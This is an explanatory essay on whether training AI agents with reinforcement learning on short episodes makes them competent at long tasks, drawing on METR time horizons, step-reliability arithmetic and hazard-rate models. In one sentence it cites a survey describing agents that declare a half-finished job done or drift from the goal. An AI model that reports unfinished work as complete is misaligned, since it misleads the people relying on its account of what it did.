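# Does training AI agents on short tasks make them competent at long ones?

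## What is in dispute, and the three lengths that "horizon" can mean

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, through a surrounding program called a scaffold or harness. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. One action together with the response it gets is a step. Agents can now finish long tasks. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an error range from under two hours to over twenty.

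Researchers disagree about where competence at long tasks comes from. Some credit making fewer mistakes per step and recovering from them better, which an agent could learn on tasks lasting minutes. Others think an agent has to practice on tasks lasting hours to become competent at them, and such practice is slow and expensive.

### How a model learns to act

Developers build these models in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model learns programming languages, the contents of manuals and many written accounts of how people solve problems. It gets no practice in dealing with the results of its own actions, because it only predicts text that already exists.

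Reinforcement learning supplies that practice. The developer sets a task, lets the model attempt all of it, and scores the result. One complete attempt, from the first action to the reward, is an episode (researchers also call it a rollout), and the full record of its steps is a trajectory. In coding the score is usually an outcome reward, which arrives once, at the end: a program tests the submitted work and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. After many episodes the developer changes the weights so that actions from successful attempts become more likely. In the simplest version of the method, each episode changes the weights in proportion to

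$$(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here T is the number of steps, R the reward and b the average reward on that task. The symbol s_t stands for everything the agent has seen before step t, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the model gave to the action it took. Each term in the sum is a push towards repeating one action. Every term is multiplied by the same number, R − b, so a clever third step and a disastrous fortieth get the same weight. Only averaging over many episodes tells them apart. Working out which steps caused the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as T grows. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found throughout that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks need more steps, and that researchers respond by creating feedback on individual steps.

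The method also needs a result that can be checked. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can verify an answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success on a long task is slow to confirm even when the final test is clear.

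### Three lengths

People use "horizon" for at least three quantities. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human. Chen and colleagues use the word for the number of sequential decisions or actions a task requires. The third quantity is episode length, the running time of an attempt or the number of tokens the model writes during it, which matters to anyone who pays for training.

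One of METR's tasks shows how much these lengths can differ. It asks for a short Python script that converts data files from one format to another, and the worker has to infer the conversion rules from example files. It takes people 56 minutes. METR does not publish step counts for it, so the figures below are invented, though the behaviours behind them are real. Suppose an agent takes twelve steps to list the folder, open some examples, write the script in one go, run it, compare the output, repair a rule it misread, and submit. Suppose also that each step takes 20 seconds and uses 1,000 tokens.

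| Same task, three ways of working | Human working time | Steps | Running time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes the script in one command | 56 min | 12 | 4 min | 12,000 |
| Agent writes a 40-line script one line per command (5 seconds and 100 tokens each) | 56 min | 51 | 7 min | 15,000 |
| Scaffold drafts a plan and six candidate commands before each step | 56 min | 12 | 28 min | 84,000 |

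*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, describes both of the odder ways of working. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a file line by line with separate commands, and one of the paper's scaffolds generated a plan and six candidate commands each time before running the best-scoring one.

The human time for a task also depends on who does it. On real issues from one of Kwa and colleagues' own code repositories, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than skilled contractors who had never seen the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR mostly times people without prior context, so in its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. METR also stresses there that a time horizon is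 not the time an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

METR's measure uses human time, even though an agent works in steps. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the measure, said in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the number of actions a task requires is one intuition for what the measure is meant to capture, but that it is "very difficult to operationalize". Human time is only a rough substitute. Rein's example of a bad fit is a task that asks for two inputs on which a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, gives the same output. METR estimates that the task takes a person many hours, but much of the difficulty lies in knowing the right attack, so it requires fewer actions than its length in hours suggests.

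In training, the number of steps determines how hard credit assignment is and how many chances the agent has to fail. Running time and tokens determine the resources an episode uses. Human working time matters when measuring the finished agent, and most published claims refer to this length.

### From completion times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single-step tasks that take a person seconds, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password. Another 97 came from a suite of software tasks called HCAST and ranged from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven were machine-learning research problems, which they fixed at eight hours each. Code scores every task.

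Kwa and colleagues then had professionals attempt most of the tasks. They set each task's length t to the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), so that one very slow worker does not dominate the result. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings. Kwa and colleagues discarded failed attempts, which they think makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because people failed many of those tasks more than half the time.

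Next they ran each agent about eight times per task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each agent's fitted curve has two parameters, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Written as odds, the curve is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. With β = 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then have odds of 1 to 8 on an eight-hour task, or about an 11% chance of success.

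Under the same formula, the horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out in its Gradient Updates newsletter that going from 50% to 80% success multiplies the odds by four and so cuts the horizon to about a quarter. By the same calculation, requiring 99% success would cut a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The 99% figure is pure extrapolation, and METR thinks measuring it would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of lengths.

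An agent may succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Part of what looks like unreliability at a given length therefore comes from particular things the agent cannot do.

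Human time also doesn't measure difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes the more basic objection that time does not put different kinds of difficulty on one scale at all. For example, Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to traverse the Northwest Passage, but it is hard to see in what sense the voyage was three-fifths as hard. I think this is a strong objection to comparing horizons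 across fields, and METR itself finds horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

Nearly all the evidence on training comes from software, where this measure is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons. Using it, Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026), with a larger set of tasks, estimated a doubling every 131 days since 2023.

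### The two positions

Suppose a developer trains an agent only on episodes of up to L steps and then tests it on tasks that need many more.

The short-episode view holds that, for some modest L, further training on episodes of that length keeps raising success on much longer tasks. Its proponents argue that long tasks consist mostly of ordinary steps, so an agent that gets more of them right, and notices and repairs its mistakes, will get further. On this view, an episode only needs to be long enough for the agent to make a mistake and repair it. The closest statement in METR's work is by Kwa and colleagues, who write that longer horizons seem to come mainly from "greater reliability, ability to adapt to mistakes, logical reasoning, and capacity for tool use". They are describing how newer models behave, which leaves open what kind of training produced that behavior.

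On the long-episode view, more training at any fixed L stops helping beyond some task length, and going further requires long-episode training, meaning episodes about as long as the target tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that this requirement will slow progress because the rollouts are long.

The two views predict different results if training continues with L fixed. One predicts that success on long tasks will keep climbing, and the other that it will level off. An intermediate result is also possible, in which success keeps climbing but each further gain takes more short episodes than the last. Pretraining makes the test harder to interpret, because a model pretrained on thousands of accounts of long projects may need only a little practice to bring out abilities it already has.

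Epoch AI argues that if short tasks were all that mattered, automating every one-second task would automate the whole economy, since any job can be split into seconds. It calls this conclusion absurd, because cutting work up so finely makes each piece depend on context from the others and makes credit hard to assign. The argument rules out an L of one second but not one of ten minutes or an hour, and the disagreement is about whether any such length is enough.

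### Three questions inside "transfer"

Horizon generalization is success on tasks that need more steps than any task seen in training. Evidence for it can mean different things, depending on what the extra steps contain.

A longer task may consist of more steps of the same kind. For example, an agent learns to correct one configuration file and then has to correct forty. It needs no new skill, but it has forty chances to make a mistake and a growing record of earlier work to keep track of. Even in such tasks, it can be hard to tell why an agent failed. One of METR's repository issues asked for simple comments across ten Python files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, but three models from 2024 failed in all of about 30 runs. The task's length may have been the cause, but Kwa and colleagues suspect that the models struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

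The extra steps may instead combine known skills in a new order. One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, with no loss of function. An agent might have learned to profile slow programs, write code for graphics processors and test for unchanged behaviour in separate short episodes. Success on the forty configuration files would not show whether it can chain these skills and choose their order itself.

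Long tasks may instead require skills that short ones don't. METR pictures a multi-hour task as debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals more bugs that can't be understood without remembering earlier attempts. It does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. In real long work, early choices constrain later ones. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from the goal. The first and last of these failures have little chance to occur in a two-minute episode. The long-episode view is much stronger if many skills are needed only in long tasks, but it loses most of its force if most of those skills appear in smaller form within twenty minutes of work.

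An experiment that lengthens a puzzle by repeating the same move is evidence only about adding more steps of the same kind, not about the debugging case.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a developer has 100,000 agent-hours, where one agent-hour is one agent running for an hour, and each episode gives one reward. Two-minute episodes would give 3 million rewards, 240 times as many as the 12,500 from eight-hour episodes. At 20 seconds a step, the agents take 18 million steps in either case, but the short episodes give one reward for every 6 steps and the long ones give one for every 1,440.

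If the agent passes only one long task in ten, the 12,500 episodes contain 1,250 successes to learn from. Long episodes also slow down training updates. A developer who updates the weights only after a round of episodes finishes can make at most three updates a day with eight-hour episodes, compared with 720 for two-minute ones. Running more agents in parallel does not shorten the round.

The calculation counts rewards, not how much an agent learns from them, and one success on a hard eight-hour task may teach something that no number of two-minute tasks would, as the long-episode view claims. An episode that spends most of its eight hours waiting for a program to finish also uses few tokens, so it costs less than its running time suggests. The eight hours here are running time, so an agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish what METR calls an eight-hour task in two hours,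 and the budget would buy 50,000 episodes rather than 12,500. Still, with a fixed budget, every doubling of episode length halves the number of rewards. If the short-episode view is right, developers can largely avoid this loss as they aim for longer tasks, but if the long-episode view is right, they face it again each time the target doubles.

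## How small gains in step reliability lengthen the tasks an agent can finish

The case for short, cheap episodes rests on a multiplication. Suppose a task takes N steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^N$$

To find the length at which success drops to some rate s, set p^N equal to s and solve for N:

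$$N_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance at 693 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold lengthens the tasks about tenfold. If p is the share of steps the agent gets right, the 50% length is ln 0.5 / ln p. For p near 1, ln p is almost exactly −(1 − p), so this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

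| Step reliability | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

Pessimists used this multiplication first. In a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, argued that errors compound over a long output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar assumptions but concludes that once step reliability is high, tiny gains greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the 50% length (the number of steps an agent can finish half the time), while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35. To move from 64 steps to 128, 256 and then 512, an agent needs step reliabilities of roughly 98.9%,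 99.5%, 99.7% and 99.9%. On a benchmark of single steps, progress would seem to slow even as the length of finished tasks kept doubling.

Short episodes also seem to make mistakes easier to find. Over the same 100,000 agent-hours, or 18 million steps, an agent with 99.9% step reliability makes about 18,000 mistakes however the developer divides up the steps. In six-step episodes, nearly every mistake falls in a separate episode, so the developer has only six steps to search for it. In 1,440-step episodes, the mistakes fall in about 9,500 failed episodes, and the developer has 1,440 steps to search in each. The drawback of short episodes is that 994 out of 1,000 succeed, and an expected success barely changes the weights. But if the mistakes that ruin long tasks also occur in short ones, short episodes make them easier to locate.

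The formula gives the increase in task length from a tenfold cut in errors, but not the amount of training needed to achieve that cut. If each further cut takes ten times as much training as the one before, a developer needs ten times as many short episodes to get an agent that can finish tasks ten times as long. This may or may not be more efficient than training on long episodes.

### "Nines of reliability"

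Researchers at AI companies were making this argument before anyone had measured it well. In Patel's 2024 interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, Patel suggested that agents hadn't taken off because models couldn't stay on a task for hours. Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, disagreed and said it was "more about nines of reliability". Each nine is a tenfold cut in errors, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Patel objected that unreliability in a chain of tasks is what makes long work hard. Douglas agreed but said the problem was the base rate. Models solved 90% of the individual tasks, he said, and chaining them would stop being a problem at 99%. An agent completes ten such tasks in a row 35% of the time if its success rate on each is 90%, and 90% of the time if that rate is 99%.

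Douglas expected the extra nine of reliability to come from the next increase in model scale. He didn't mention training on short episodes there, so his remark is better evidence that small gains in step reliability lengthen the tasks an agent can finish than that short-task training produces those gains. He also said that nobody had properly studied success over long chains of steps.

A year later, Douglas had changed his mind. He was working on reinforcement learning at Anthropic by the time of Patel's 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, where he said that missing nines were "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting them". He instead pointed to missing context, changes that span many files, and loosely defined work that takes a lot of discovery and iteration. His colleague Trenton Bricken still thought missing nines were the problem, and argued that models can do much more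 than users assume when they are prompted and scaffolded well.

After giving an error rate in his first answer, Douglas listed kinds of work in his second. He thought that reinforcement learning had already produced expert-level reliability on short, checkable problems in competitive programming and mathematics, while long-running agents were only taking their "first stumbling steps". The gap closed quickly, and by that December METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was close to five hours. It isn't clear from the interview whether longer training episodes or more of the same short ones closed it.

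### Execution alone

Real tasks require knowledge, planning and execution, so an agent that fails could be lacking any of them. Sinha and colleagues built a task that tests only execution. They give the model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn is one step, in which the model is given one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge, and the sequence of words supplies the plan.

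Seven openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights and Google's Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion, each attempted 100 sequences. They had to reply with only the total. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their performance then fell sharply. Even for the largest Qwen3, which did best, the chance of an unbroken run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the formula, a 50% length of 15 turns means a step reliability of about 95.5%, while a model that held 99% throughout would have a 50% length of 69 turns.

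Larger models lasted longer, which is the paper's main evidence that scale improves execution. This is a little surprising, since the smaller models already knew how to do a single step. The gains did not seem to shrink with size, but Sinha and colleagues did not fit a law to the gains because they had at most four sizes per family. On ordinary agent tasks, model size seems more weakly linked to reliability. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.36 between step reliability and the logarithm of model size across a range of open models, with diminishing returns and no model perfect on any non-trivial task.

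The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total, and combining that with the lookup lowered accuracy further. A developer who had tested only lookup and addition would have predicted much longer runs than the models managed.

To find out why later turns go worse than early ones, Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the conversation. With more wrong answers in the history, it fell further. They call this second effect self-conditioning. A model that predicts likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion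 weights, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a fully correct history, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers rose.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, did not have this weakness. The Qwen3 models in reasoning mode kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even after a history made up entirely of wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may shift a model from continuing its context towards succeeding at the task. Alternatively, the models may have been unaffected because the scaffold removes earlier reasoning from the conversation and their new reasoning never referred back to their old answers. If the second explanation is right, this robustness would carry over poorly to real work. In the running-sum task, every word stays in view, so a model can recompute the total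 from scratch, but an agent that overwrote the wrong file may have no way to restore it.

In a last experiment, Sinha and colleagues put many words into one turn and searched for the most words a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that answered directly summed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, those figures would imply step reliabilities of about 99.8%, 99.95% and 99.99%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would produce an eighteenfold difference in length. The researchers warn that a model could in principle add a list in parallel, so the test may eventually stop measuring a sequence of steps. They found a similar pattern with chains of matrix products, which are harder to do in parallel.

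The paper acknowledges several limits. Doing well on the running sum is necessary but far from sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real agents choose among many possible actions, several different plans may be right, and the plan determines how many steps there are and how hard each one is. The scoring gives no credit for noticing and correcting an error. The findings describe the models of 2025, and fine-tuning on the task might change the results. For the question of training, the larger gap is that the experiment compares models of different sizes without varying how they were trained. It shows that better execution lets a model finish a longer simple task, but it can't show that training on short episodes would have produced the better execution.

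### A half-life in human minutes

Steps are awkward to count outside a toy task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human working time, which METR had already measured. He supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate λ, so that its chance of failing in the next human minute of the task, given no failure so far, is always the same. Success on a task that takes a person t minutes is then

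$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

This formula has the same form as the law of radioactive decay, and its half-life, h, is the agent's 50% time horizon. It is p^N with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Dividing the work into smaller pieces doesn't change the odds, so a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed.

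The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's first set of results, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considers this close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons across AI models, so the ratio was consistently lower than predicted. The AI models attempted the same tasks, so these shortfalls aren't independent, but they suggest that success declines more gradually with task length than the half-life model predicts.

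Ord fitted a curve that assumes agents fail at a constant rate to METR's results for six agents. It fit about as well as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord saw a reason to prefer his curve in its having one adjustable number where METR's has two, but he did not formally compare them and asked for someone to do so. He has since added a note to the online version of his paper saying that agents probably don't fail at a constant rate.

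The half-life model and METR's curve give similar success rates on short tasks but very different ones on long tasks. For an agent with a one-hour horizon attempting an eight-hour task, the half-life model gives a 0.4% chance of success (one half to the eighth power), while METR's curve with β = 1 gives 11%. Over 12,500 attempts, that is about 50 successes to learn from under the half-life model and about 1,400 under METR's curve. Whether a developer can train on full-length episodes at all may therefore depend on which curve is more accurate.

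The shape of the curve also affects how much each gain in reliability lengthens tasks. If the hazard rate is constant, cutting it by some factor lengthens all the horizons by that factor. Ord writes that this holds whatever the shape of the curve, but in general it does not. Halving the hazard throughout a task turns a 25% success rate into 50%, so the new 50% horizon is the old 25% horizon. On the half-life curve, that is twice the old 50% horizon. On METR's curve with β = 1, where the hazard falls as the task goes on, it is three times the old 50% horizon. If the hazard rose during the task, it would be less than twice.

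Taken at face value, though, the model explains a good deal with one number, the hazard rate. In METR's early data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days respectively, as they would if the hazard rate halved every seven months. At that pace, each extra nine of reliability (going from 90% to 99%, for example) takes about two years. Ord also reads the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

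People succeeded more often on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing failed subtasks. He also points out that the graph pools people of different abilities, and a mixture of different half-lives always declines more slowly than a single one.

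### What the argument assumes

To get from here to the short-episode view, four things have to be true:

- steps fail independently of one another;
- one failure ends the task;
- all steps are alike;
- the step reliability that an agent learns in short episodes holds deep into long ones.

All four assumptions are doubtful, but some matter more than others. If steps depend on one another, or agents repair their mistakes, the numbers change, sometimes in the agent's favor. The view that training on short episodes is enough for long tasks becomes much harder to defend if steps differ in kind or reliability decays.

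Researchers have most directly tested the assumption that steps fail independently. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares p^N, the success rate this assumption predicts, with results from 23,392 episodes across ten models. One model, Qwen3 30B, passed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it passed only 22.2% of those. The paper's explanation is that an agent with a wrong hypothesis tends to stick to it. However, the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the fourth power of 76.3%, which is 34%. On very long tasks the average was 52.1%. Across the ten models, decay looks less uniformly fast than Qwen3 30B's results suggest.

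Dependence between errors can raise an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on average, but half its runs are flawless and the other half run at 98%. It succeeds on a 69-step task 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the errors were spread evenly across runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^N as only a baseline, with true success possibly well above or below it. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and think the evidence suggests that runs either go fine or go badly wrong, for reasons nobody can yet predict.

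The formula p^N gives the chance of success only if one failure ends the task. That is true of the running sum but not of most software work, where a mistyped command usually just uses up a step and returns an error message. An agent that repairs its mistakes can finish tasks that p^N gives it almost no chance of finishing, so the formula's estimates are mostly too low for this kind of work.

Treating all steps as equally reliable can be misleading, because a few hard steps may cause most of an agent's failures. Arbuzov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that reliability over long outputs depends on a handful of decision points. Their argument is about the tokens a model writes, but it also applies to an agent's steps. In a 1,000-step task with 990 routine steps at 99.99% reliability and ten consequential steps at 95%, the agent would succeed 54% of the time. Making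 every routine step perfect would raise that only to 60%, while halving the error rate on the ten hard steps would raise it to 70%. Training on short episodes therefore helps a lot if they contain the same kinds of hard step. But a six-step episode won't contain a step like choosing a design that has to hold up for the next 900 steps.

METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always passed about a third and always failed another third. If each run were a series of independent chances to fail, with even odds of success overall, eight runs of a task would all pass or all fail less than 1% of the time. This suggests that a large part of the failure rate comes from things the agent reliably can't do. Ord's curve could still fit, because longer tasks are more likely to require at least one ability the agent lacks. But then "reliability" would be the wrong name for what improves,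 and a developer would need short episodes that cover the missing abilities rather than ones that make familiar abilities more reliable.

Finally, an agent may be less reliable at step 500 than at step 5. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on the first turn but failing by the fifteenth. On the long agent tasks in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, models got an average of 58% of steps right during the opening third of a run but only 44% during the final third. Part of that drop may be because the harder work comes later in the tasks.

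A decline of this kind would limit how much short training can raise success on long tasks, as the long-episode view predicts. Suppose short episodes bring an agent to 99.9% reliability per step, and it holds that level for the first 460 steps of a 690-step task but drops to 99% for the last 230. Under the formula, a constant 99.9% would give 50% success, but this agent succeeds only 6% of the time. Even if more short episodes made the first 460 steps flawless, success would reach only 10%, because the remaining mistakes happen in conditions that no short episode reproduces.

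Reasoning models may be less affected by earlier mistakes, given how well the Qwen3 models coped with a history of wrong answers. In Patel's 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder) — Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI*, Schulman said that most training data at the time covered single steps, and that training on longer projects would make models "a lot better". But he also thought that a strong enough model might need only a few examples of getting back on track, or none, because it could generalize from other things it had learned.

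## Whether agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer

The half-life model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer, agents will finish more long tasks than the model predicts. If it rises during a run, the case for training on long episodes becomes stronger.

### Letting the failure rate change

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for lifetimes, such as those of machine parts. On this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and the hazard rate at that length, are

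$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}$$

A larger scale s stretches the curve towards longer tasks, and the shape k determines whether the hazard changes with task length. With k = 1, the hazard is 1/s at every length, as in the half-life model. The hazard rises with length if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, for example, the hazard at ten hours is 40% of the hazard at one hour.

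Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model in the data. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while people who attempted the same tasks had about 0.37. Newer and more capable models had a much lower overall hazard, but k showed no relation to model size. Hamilton puts little weight on the last result because weak models fail almost at once, which leaves little data to fit.

Ord, who had proposed the constant rate, accepted the correction within two weeks in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He didn't treat the better fit as decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number, here k, always fits at least as well. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. He puts the typical k for agents at about 0.6.

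The curves differ most on tasks far from the 50% horizon. The table gives success rates for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 6-minute task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 93% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, typical agent (k = 0.6) | 84% | 9% |
| Weibull, people (k = 0.37) | 74% | 22% |
| METR's logistic curve (β = 1) | 91% | 11% |

With k = 0.6, a developer who runs 12,500 eight-hour attempts gets about 1,100 successes instead of the 50 the half-life model predicts, so training on full-length episodes looks much less hopeless. The same curve also strengthens the case for training on short episodes, because an agent that fails 16% of its six-minute tasks rather than 7% makes more than twice as many mistakes that cheap training can correct.

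The data favor a falling rate over a constant one, but they don't show that the Weibull curve is the right one. Hamilton found that it fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a METR statistician left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The Weibull curve did about as well as the usual logistic curve. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, which suggests that differences in slope between models are mostly noise. The choice of curve matters a great deal at extreme success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and that the data can't show which is right.

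### Claude Opus 4.5 and the 80% horizon

A model's 50% and 80% horizons are enough to calculate k, if the Weibull curve is right. At the 50% horizon, (t₅₀/s)^k equals ln 2, or 0.693. At the 80% horizon, (t₈₀/s)^k equals −ln 0.8, or 0.223. Dividing one by the other removes s:

$$\left(\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}\right)^{k} = \frac{0.223}{0.693} = 0.322 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = 0.322^{1/k}$$

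If agents fail at a constant rate, their 80% horizon (the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time) should be 0.32 times their 50% horizon. In a Weibull model, where a shape parameter k below 1 means the failure rate falls as a task goes on, k = 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to k between about 0.63 and 0.82. Hamilton got much the same range by fitting the curve directly.

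Claude Opus 4.5 had an unusually wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, and its 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Those figures come from METR's old suite of tasks. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.093, so k = ln 0.322 / ln 0.093, or about 0.48, roughly halfway between the values for a typical agent and for the people.

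That number is less informative than it looks. METR fits a logistic curve, on which the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is (1/4)^(1/β). The 27 minutes is therefore calculated from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, and k = 0.48 only converts the logistic curve into a Weibull curve. When Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve directly to the model's results, k came out close to that of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who had expected the wide gap between the horizons to come with a k closer to that of humans.

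Failures on very easy tasks may explain part of the gap. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success for the later Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those changes alone would raise the implied k from about 0.5 to about 0.75. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons. The figures for Opus 4.5 predate that correction.

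Task length may also be a poor predictor of whether Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but on about half of those lasting four to sixteen. A curve in which success only falls as tasks get longer cannot fit both results.

### What happens inside a run

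Ord's title describes the hazard as declining "as a task goes on", and Hamilton suggests that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task. METR's data can't show this, because the analysis has only each task's length and whether the run passed, not when it went wrong. The fitted hazard therefore compares short tasks with long ones. Hamilton warns that length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in these data. Two other studies that look at agents' steps seem at first to contradict Hamilton.

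In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou sorted 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. The tasks cover software, web research and document processing, and each model tried each task three times with each of two scaffolds. If errors were independent, a model that passes a share p of short tasks should pass p² of the medium ones, which they count as about twice as long, and p⁴ of the long ones. They conclude that success falls faster than this for most models.

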